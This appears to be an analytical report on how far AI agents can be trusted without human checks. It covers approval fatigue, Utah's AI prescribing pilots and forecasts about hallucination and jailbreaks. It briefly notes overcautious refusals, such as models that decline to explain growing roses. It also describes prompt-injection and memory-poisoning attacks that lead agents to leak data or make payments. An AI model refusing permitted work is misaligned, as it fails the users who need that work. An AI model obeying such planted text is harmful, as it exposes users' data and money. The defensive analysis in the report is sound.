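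People may pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. The higher rate suggests that people were reading the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends that people confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, and warns that requests people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

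### How much autonomy users already grant

Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. For people who had been running the agent with no checks, auto mode means more supervision, though by software.

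In an earlier Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarises, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in.

Long unattended runs were still unusual in that study. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the agents' tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If operators could identify those irreversible actions in advance, requiring approval only for them would mean over 99% fewer requests than requiring it for every action.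 This is difficult because agents sometimes misjudge what they can undo.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A medical pilot programme in Utah shows how an operator can loosen supervision in stages. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised the company's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or create a new treatment.

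ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

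The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches this. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a different schedule, with daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last.

To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, with no serious adverse events and no missed "hard stops". A hard stop is a rule that blocks a patient or refers them to a person, for example if they are pregnant or have severe acne. The state must also approve each advance in writing. A severe adverse event at any point returns the pilot to full physician review.

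The economics are similar to those in the worked example. The app costs from $4.99 a month, so a $5 physician check would use up the first month's fee. Most wrong choices among mild acne creams do little harm and are easy to correct, so checking a sample of cases is reasonable for ordinary errors, but not for rare and serious harms.

### Whether 500 patients could reveal a rare harm

The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, assuming that cases are independent and that somebody notices every one.

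| True rate of the harm | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A harm that affected one patient in 1,000 would therefore probably not appear before the pilot moved to sampling. Even if none of 500 patients were harmed, that would only show that the rate of harm was below about 0.6%. The first 100 patients also add little evidence, because physicians can stop a bad prescription before it hurts anyone.

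The hard stops are even more difficult to test, because only patients who should trigger one provide any evidence. If ten of the 500 applicants were pregnant and the system stopped all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A stop that relies on the questionnaire also fails if the patient doesn't know about the condition or doesn't report it.

Agreement with physicians doesn't measure harm. The system would pass if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, but those five might be matters of taste or might include a dangerous mistake. The true disagreement rate could also be just over 10%. Physicians who see many sensible prescriptions in a row may also begin to approve them by habit, as the testers did with commands. The state could measure this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first stage and counting how many the physicians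 catch.

The stages are still useful, because they limit how many people a common fault could affect before someone noticed it. Doctors also know the risks of these treatments from decades of use, so the main new risk is that the system chooses badly or mistakes another condition for acne. Those are good reasons to begin with acne, but they don't justify using the same numbers for drugs that can kill.

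Utah has already tightened one such rule. Doctronic, which runs an earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions, could at first move on from full review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 within each group of medications, so that reviews of easy medications don't count towards difficult ones. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. About three months after launch, physicians still had to authorise every renewal, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. TechTarget reports that physicians considered 31% of the system's referrals to them too cautious. Referring too many cases is safer than referring too few, but how often the system fails to refer a case that needs a physician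 matters more.

### The standard for human workers

Hospitals let new doctors work alone without first watching them write 4,800 flawless prescriptions. Demanding a comparable record from an agent can seem unfair, especially when the human checkers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

Part of the difference is justified. A doctor's training and licence are evidence of good judgement even in situations the exams didn't cover, while an agent that scores well on tests can fail when a request is reworded. A flaw in a model also affects everyone who uses it, which is usually far more people than one doctor treats. Doctors work slowly enough for colleagues to notice problems, and they can lose their careers over a serious mistake.

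An AI agent is most fairly compared with how people actually do the job. In an April 2026 letter about Doctronic, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without this patients may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". This concern about late detection is serious, but the board is describing what clinicians should do, and a busy clinic may renew prescriptions with little thought. Similarly, 95% agreement with physicians means little unless we know how often two physicians agree with each other. Nolla's first stage could provide that figure, because two physicians judge every case.

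Responsibility for a task is harder to hand to an AI agent than the task itself. Each prescription in Utah's pilots carries a licensed physician's name, but in the last stage of Nolla's pilot no physician will have read most of them. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract between the state and Nolla, forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. It is unknown how courts would divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said of Doctronic in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

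### What security agencies, regulators and insurers ask

Official advice is more cautious than current practice. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies abroad published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. ASD summarises it as advice to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks, strictly limit their privileges and monitor them continuously. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its call for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when an agent deletes critical records. The guidance tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

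In July, ASD advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. On 11 August, ASD told individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default.

The evidence on approval fatigue supports Anthropic's position on routine steps, since a person who approves hundreds of them will miss most of the dangerous ones. It doesn't weaken ASD's advice about low-risk tasks, limited privileges or approval of high-impact actions. That advice follows from the inequality, because each measure either reduces L or saves human attention for cases where L is large. But the guidance doesn't put a number on "low-risk", so an operator can't tell whether a $500 refund qualifies.

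Regulators concentrate on what happens after a failure. According to Help Net Security, DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, requires firms to report major incidents within four hours, and NIS2, the EU's wider cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, but both concern developers of the most advanced models. Utah requires its pilot programs to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. These deadlines help only if someone has noticed the incident, so an operator who stops checking results still needs good records and a person or system to review them.

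Insurance requirements are also beginning to appear. Before enrolling any patients, companies in Utah's pilots must either insure themselves or buy cover that explicitly includes clinical risks from AI. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. Setting a price usefully forces an insurer to estimate p and L. But if many of its customers use the same model, one fault could lead them all to claim at once, so a long period without claims may not mean the cover is cheap to provide.

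### Which present uses meet the test

The table applies the test to some common uses, correcting for irreversible, shared, late and deliberate harm. The classifications are judgements, and operators with unusual data or unusually valuable accounts should be stricter.

| Use | Meets the test? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments on an isolated computer | Yes | Failures waste computing time and reach nobody else |
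| Writing code on a private copy of a project | Yes | The operator can discard the work, and others see it only after review |
| Gathering public information for a low-stakes choice | Yes | A mistake costs little, even if a planted review causes it |
| Sorting email | With limited permissions | The agent may label messages and write drafts, but not send or delete |
| Paying invoices | With limited permissions | It may pay known suppliers at saved accounts, up to a fixed amount |
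| Issuing refunds | With limited permissions | Caps per customer and per day keep the loss small |
| Prescribing mild acne treatments | With limited permissions, on trial | The list of drugs is short, but the evidence can't rule out rare harm |
| Changing live databases or infrastructure | No | One mistake can be very costly, and existing tests can't show a low enough rate |
| Changing a supplier's bank details because of an email | No | Attackers seek out this step, and the money may be gone before anyone notices |
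| Handling a private mailbox with open web access and freedom to send | No | One planted text could lead the agent to leak everything it can read |

Companies that run agents overnight often stay within the first group. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has research agents work alone through the night and return code changes for review in the morning. No change reaches the main project until a person has looked at it. Those reviewers can get tired too, especially as agents produce more code.

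For the uses in the middle group, better limits can help more than a better model. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of failures. If a refund agent can lose at most $50 per case, checking every refund saves money only when the agent fails more than 12.5% of the time. If the limit is $5,000, that threshold falls to one failure in 800 cases. The operator can set the $50 limit today, but showing that the agent fails less than once in 800 cases would take about 2,400 cases without a failure, and that record could become worthless as soon as a customer learns how to fool the agent.

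## How to judge a claim that these problems will soon be largely solved

An operator could skip much of this work if agents were about to become dependable. Well-placed people have made such predictions since 2023, and enough of the deadlines have passed to check them.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Most of these forecasts concern hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. This kind of ordinary error affected chatbots before many people used agents, so it has the longest record.

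| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Hallucinations in "a much, much better place", and no longer a topic | Mid-2025 | Probably better, but still a topic |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI | Hallucinations "largely eliminated" | 2025 | False as most people would read it |
| September 2023 | Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry | GPT-5 will still hallucinate | Release of GPT-5 (August 2025) | True |
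| April 2024 | Raza Habib, head of the start-up Humanloop | Hallucinations solved "within a year" | April 2025 | False |
| June 2024 | David Dalrymple, of the British research agency ARIA | Jailbreaks solved | End of 2024 | False |
| Start of 2025 | Gary Marcus | Agents "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Mostly true |

Whether Suleyman's forecast came true depends on what "largely eliminated" means. According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast, then reported that Suleyman counted a model as having "largely eliminated" hallucinations if it was still wrong 20% of the time. The forecast may well have come true by that standard for everyday questions, but nobody had agreed which questions would count. It failed by the ordinary meaning of the words. In early November 2025, traders on Manifold's play-money market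 *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 8%.

By then concern had also shifted from the text models produce to the actions they take. In December 2025 Suleyman, who now ran Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg (2025) that a Copilot feature that acts in a browser "doesn't always get it right".

Altman's forecast was partly too vague to be proved wrong. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, quotes him as expecting the improvement in "a year and a half, two years", after which "we won't still talk about these". The second part was wrong. Crovitz's own prediction, that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024, is even vaguer.

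Habib at least gave a mechanism, which Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. A model's confidence matches its accuracy well before developers train it on human preferences, and that training spoils the match. Habib concluded that developers only had to preserve the calibration the model already had. Calibration did improve in later models, but Rabanser and colleagues found in 2026 that models were still poor at identifying their own failures on open-ended tasks. Habib identified a part of the problem that developers could work on, but mistook it for most of the problem.

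Dalrymple's optimism came from circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it moves towards a harmful answer. Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) paraphrases his standard for a solution, under which a company could offer a model with dangerous capabilities to the public and reliably expect users not to extract them. Dan Hendrycks, who had helped develop the method, wrote on that page that resistance to single-message attacks was "looking promising". He later pointed out that three models built partly on circuit breakers remained unbroken in a competition with about 500 entrants. Another user replied that models of this kind also refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to grow roses.

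By mid-December 2024, traders gave the forecast a 4% chance. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers every time. In December 2025, Xander Davies of AISI said his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test (Davies 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

The sceptics' successes also need some discounting. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", according to GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), a condition that would have excused the prediction if it had failed. Marcus's forecast about agents in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* set no threshold for "reliable". Marcus later judged it correct, along with 15 of 16 other high-confidence predictions. The verdict on agents seems fair for most unsupervised work, but by then Claude Opus 4.5 could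 complete 49-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, which is more than a very narrow use.

Other sceptical claims have no date and can't be proved wrong. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable". She also predicted, more usefully, that the errors left after improvement would be the obscure ones that readers find harder to notice.

Optimists have done better at forecasting what models can do. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 agents would complete software tasks of eight hours or more at least half the time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. A good record on capability is therefore weak evidence that the same person will be right about dependability. But these are a few well-known forecasts, and people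 tend to remember the embarrassing ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

### Forecasts that are still open

Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that hallucinations will be roughly a fixed problem by the end of 2028. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* gave it 40%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Ren and Khoja would accept a model that hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4, or one that reliably cites sources from the internet. The market's creator first said that one copied prompt that produced a hallucination could be enough for a "no", then accepted a 99% reduction, and later suggested 95%, which would leave five times as many errors as 99%.

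Ren and Khoja's forecast could also come true even if experts can still make models hallucinate with specially written prompts. The forecast is about ordinary error, so it is not evidence that attacks will stop working.

The best-known forecasts about attacks were gloomier. In December 2025 the NCSC and OpenAI both doubted that anyone would ever solve prompt injection completely. Davies said "we're a long way from cracking it" about jailbreaks by dedicated attackers. Schulhoff argued in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". A developer who retrains a model can't be almost certain that the flaw is gone, as a programmer can after fixing ordinary software.

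In July 2026 The Decoder published the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Seven months earlier, its article *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* had warned that the problem could be "a showstopper" for agents that act on the web, and cited a failure rate of over 30% for Opus 4.5. That rate can't be compared directly with the zero reported for Opus 5, because it was for ten attempts at a model on its own, on a general benchmark, while the zero came from a browser test with auto mode on. Without auto mode, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time.

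### The march of nines

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who spent about five years on self-driving at Tesla, gave a general reason to expect slow progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a product that works 99% of the time has two, and he said "every single nine is the same amount of work".

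Time horizons give a rough way to convert this into years. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of a task, its failure rate on short tasks is inversely proportional to its 50% horizon. Another nine of reliability then requires a horizon ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. That takes about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 13 if it doubles every four. Going from 90% to 99.99% on the same task would take nearly six years at the slower rate, or a little over three at the faster one.

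The calculation supports Karpathy's pattern, but it probably overstates the agents' reliability, because they fail on short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate predicts. Karpathy's claim is also about how much work the nines take, so they would arrive faster if AI did more of that work. And the claim applies to accidents, not deliberate attacks. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a defence that works 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

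### The case for optimism

The best argument that these problems will soon be largely solved has five premises:

1. Attack success rates are falling fast.
2. Results in tests carry over to products in use.
3. More capable models resist attacks better and make fewer mistakes.
4. AI-run testing and research helps defenders more than attackers.
5. People can tolerate the failures that remain.

Growing capability and AI-run research are both reasons to expect attack success rates to keep falling, so the argument could still hold if one of them turned out to be weak. But it would fail if the tests were misleading or the remaining failures were intolerable.

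### How fast attack rates are falling

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. That is a large drop between consecutive models, but reaching about 0.002% would take seven more reductions by the same factor.

Attack success rates also jump back up when testers improve their attacks. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, even without safeguards. That didn't show that coding agents were safe, because in July, attacks in a newer version of the test succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5. Anthropic's stronger attacks probably explain the difference.

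Models have made the same progress in computer use, from a worse starting point. In February, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on. In July, they succeeded in half of the scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one of 14 against Opus 5. The premise is true of the leading models if we compare them on the same version of a test. A trend based on results from different versions could show either improvement or decline.

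### From tests to products

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, the month of the Opus 5 results. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another attack used poisoned memory, corrupting the notes an agent keeps for later sessions. A test that plants text only in web pages can't measure how well an agent resists that kind of attack.

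Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens. They are still a problem for the premise, because a product can be attacked in more ways than its developer thought to test. Fixes can also be less complete than they look. According to Schulhoff, researchers reported an injection flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, and Perplexity announced a fix, but the flaw remained and the cycle began again.

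Improvements in tests probably carry over in part to real use, since a model that ignores planted commands in 129 scenarios will ignore them in many others. But a test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that none will succeed in real use, because the result depends on which attacks the testers tried.

### Capability is a weak defence

Davies compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He credits companies' targeted work on classifiers and training for the rise in the time needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours.

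Differences within a single model support his view. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The model was equally capable in both cases, so its intelligence can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Jailbreak times also varied among the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. These results predate the models of 2026, but Mythos 5 did far worse in the browser than the smaller Sonnet 5, which suggests that the pattern has continued.

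The premise is much stronger on mistakes than on hijacking, because more capable models complete longer tasks and recover from more of their errors. But doing a job better is different from being harder to hijack, so a forecast about hijacking needs separate evidence.

### Whether AI research favours defenders

OpenAI argues in its account of the Atlas browser agent that defenders have an advantage. Its automated attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the target agent and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before committing to it. Outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should find weaknesses first. It has found strategies that the company's human testers missed, including some that steer an agent through harmful work lasting tens or even hundreds of steps.

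AI's research record in 2026 makes this argument far stronger than it was when OpenAI published it in December 2025. That month, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 AI would write a number theory paper good enough for the field's leading journal. By November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in number theory. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to solve a basic logic problem. Many other results depended on that conjecture. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. An internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

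These results weaken a favourite argument of sceptics, that a problem human researchers have failed to solve in ten years is likely to stay unsolved for a while. Ten years of failure used to be good evidence for that, but it is now much weaker evidence. Nobody can rule out that AI will find a new design for language models that separates instructions from data.

Whether AI will do for security what it has done for mathematics depends on what a program can check. A program can check a finished proof, so AI can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the one that works. A program can also check whether an attack worked, for example whether it made an agent send a resignation letter. AI should therefore become very good at finding attacks, for attackers and defenders alike. But running a model can't confirm that it is secure, because that claim also covers every text nobody has tried yet.

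Part of the defence can be checked mathematically. CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary software, so AI could prove that it never lets an untrusted account number reach a payment, or find a case where it does. AI could also write the policies that such systems need, which are laborious to write by hand. It can help secure other software too. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source programs, whose maintainers can repair each one and test the repair. But someone has to state what the software should guarantee, and "the agent did what its user wanted" has no formal definition. Models have also been weaker at work that a program can't score.

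Attackers have the same tools, though usually later and with less computing power. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing their own tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026. Automated defenders can also waste their advantage by repeatedly rediscovering one trick, as Zorz described. On balance, the premise is plausible for the few companies that have the strongest models first and can update every copy at once, but doubtful for an operator who runs an older model on home-made software, because the attackers may have better AI.

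### Living with the failures that remain

Some people on both sides think the remaining failures will be tolerable. Habib told Royle that models can be useful even if they still hallucinate, because designers already build products that allow for faults, such as search engines that offer a list of links. Schulhoff, who thinks filters don't work, also thinks attacks are no concern in 99% of companies' uses, because a chatbot without tools or private data can do little damage. His claim isn't self-serving, since he sells training and testing in AI security.

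OpenAI has compared prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated either. The Decoder objected that this makes it seem acceptable for agents to be fooled, since people can learn to spot scams but only the developer can repair a model. Users indeed can't repair the model, but they can limit its permissions, and those limits largely determine whether a failure is tolerable.

Bender's prediction about obscure errors is a more serious difficulty. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and its user catches 80% of the failures, 2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. A better agent might fail on only 2% of tasks, but if its mistakes are subtler and the user, who has come to trust it, catches only 20% of them, 1.6% of tasks still go wrong unnoticed. The user is hardly any safer, even though the agent fails one-fifth as often. These numbers are invented, but the testers who rejected fewer dangerous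 commands as a session went on show that attention can fall this way.

### Four older problems

Forecasters often begin with how long similar problems took. Four comparisons come up repeatedly, and they give very different answers.

| Problem | Timeline | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on image recognition | Researchers described them in 2013 | In 2024 the best model classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly on a standard test |
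| Spam | A mass problem by the late 1990s | In 2023 Google said Gmail blocked over 99.9% of it |
| SQL injection | First documented in 1998, with a peak around 2010 | Rare on websites, but still in use |
| Self-driving cars | A self-driving van in 1986, Google's project in 2009, driverless rides for the public in Phoenix in 2020 | In service in a limited number of places |

**Image recognition** is the most discouraging. An attacker can change a picture's pixels so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the model mistakes a cat for a lorry. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks, said in a talk quoted by Willison (2024) that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on "this one small problem". He told people working on language models that their problem was harder.

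The figure of 73.71% looks worse than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported it, but also found that people misclassified many of the images that defeated the model, because the attack had spoiled the picture. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that the standard attack was unrealistically strong, since even a simple detector could spot nearly all the altered images. A language model's developer can use such detectors, close an attacker's account or have the agent check with its user, and the image test doesn't measure any of these defenses. The comparison is therefore useful for judging how hard it is to make a model itself robust, but it is a poor guide to the robustness of whole products.

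**Spam** is the comparison most favorable to optimists. Bill Gates said in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. It wasn't, but filters later became so good that most people stopped thinking about it. Like prompt injections, spam is text from strangers who adapt to the filter. Google said it blocked nearly 15 billion messages a day, so a miss rate of 0.1% would still let through about 15 million. This is tolerable because a person reads the message and usually deletes it. An agent that reads a planted instruction may act on it at once, so the same filter would be good enough for an agent that labels email but far too weak for one that makes payments.

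**SQL injection** has a cleaner fix, which separates commands from data, but its history is a warning that adoption can be slow. David C recalls that few websites had protected themselves when the attacks peaked, 12 years after the first documented one, and Malwarebytes says they still occur after 27 years. If prompt injection also took 12 years to peak, counting from when it was named in 2022, the peak would come in 2034. That is too pessimistic for the models, which a few companies can update centrally, but may be about right for the software around them, which thousands of businesses write themselves.

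**Self-driving cars** resemble agents in their ordinary errors. An impressive demonstration came decades before a dependable service, and proving high reliability takes a lot of evidence. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are safer than that. Karpathy thinks software mistakes can be comparably serious, because a mistake in important software can expose the private data of millions of people. That is true of some software, but an operator can start an agent on harmless tasks, while a car on a public road can kill somebody on its first day. Agents should therefore spread faster than driverless cars did, beginning with work where 99% reliability is enough.

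The history of spam suggests that low-stakes injection could become a minor problem within several years, but image recognition suggests that a determined expert will still be able to fool the model then. None of the four cases gives a single date for a solution.

### Seven questions for any claim

- **Which problem?** Progress on hallucination or task length says little about jailbreaks and injection.
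- **Which attacker?** A fixed list of attacks, a bored stranger and a specialist team are different opponents.
- **How many attempts?** VentureBeat cites a test in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over longer conversations.
- **In which setting?** Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in coding and broke in most computer-use scenarios, in the same month.
- **At what cost in usefulness?** A model that won't explain how to grow roses is easy to defend.
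- **Who measured it?** Developers choose their own tests, and firms that sell defences or testing have interests too.
- **By what date?** Without one, neither "soon" nor "never" can turn out to be wrong.

The table puts the questions to the most optimistic headline of 2026 and the best-known official warning.

| Question | The Decoder: Opus 5 "may have solved" it | David C: it "may never be totally mitigated" |
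|---|---|---|
| Which problem? | Prompt injection in the browser | Prompt injection of every kind |
| Which attacker? | Professional testers who adapt their attacks | Anyone |
| How many attempts? | Ten per scenario | No limit |
| Which setting? | Anthropic's own software with auto mode on | The language model itself |
| What cost in usefulness? | Not given | Not considered |
| Who measured it? | Anthropic | Nobody, since it is an argument about how models work |
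| By what date? | Already, in July 2026 | None |

The two claims hardly conflict. The headline may be right if "solved" means that a web page is unlikely to hijack the browser agent of an ordinary user of that software, but it is wrong if "solved" means that an operator can connect Opus 5 to a browser with other software and stop worrying about hijacking. Attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the safeguards were absent.

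David C's full claim is that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated "in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". That could remain true even if successful attacks became as rare as plane crashes, so it isn't a prediction that agents will always be too dangerous to use. He advises reducing the risk and avoiding uses that can't tolerate what remains.

Someone who believes that browser injection will soon be largely solved could answer all seven questions by predicting the result of a test completed by the end of 2028. In the test, independent testers would adapt their attacks and get 200 attempts at each of 300 new browsing scenarios. The prediction would be that they break none of the scenarios, and that the protected agent completes at least 95% as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Breaking none would put the share of breakable scenarios below about 1%, if the 300 were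 independent and typical of real use. A sceptic could bet against the prediction, and the bet could be settled in 2029.
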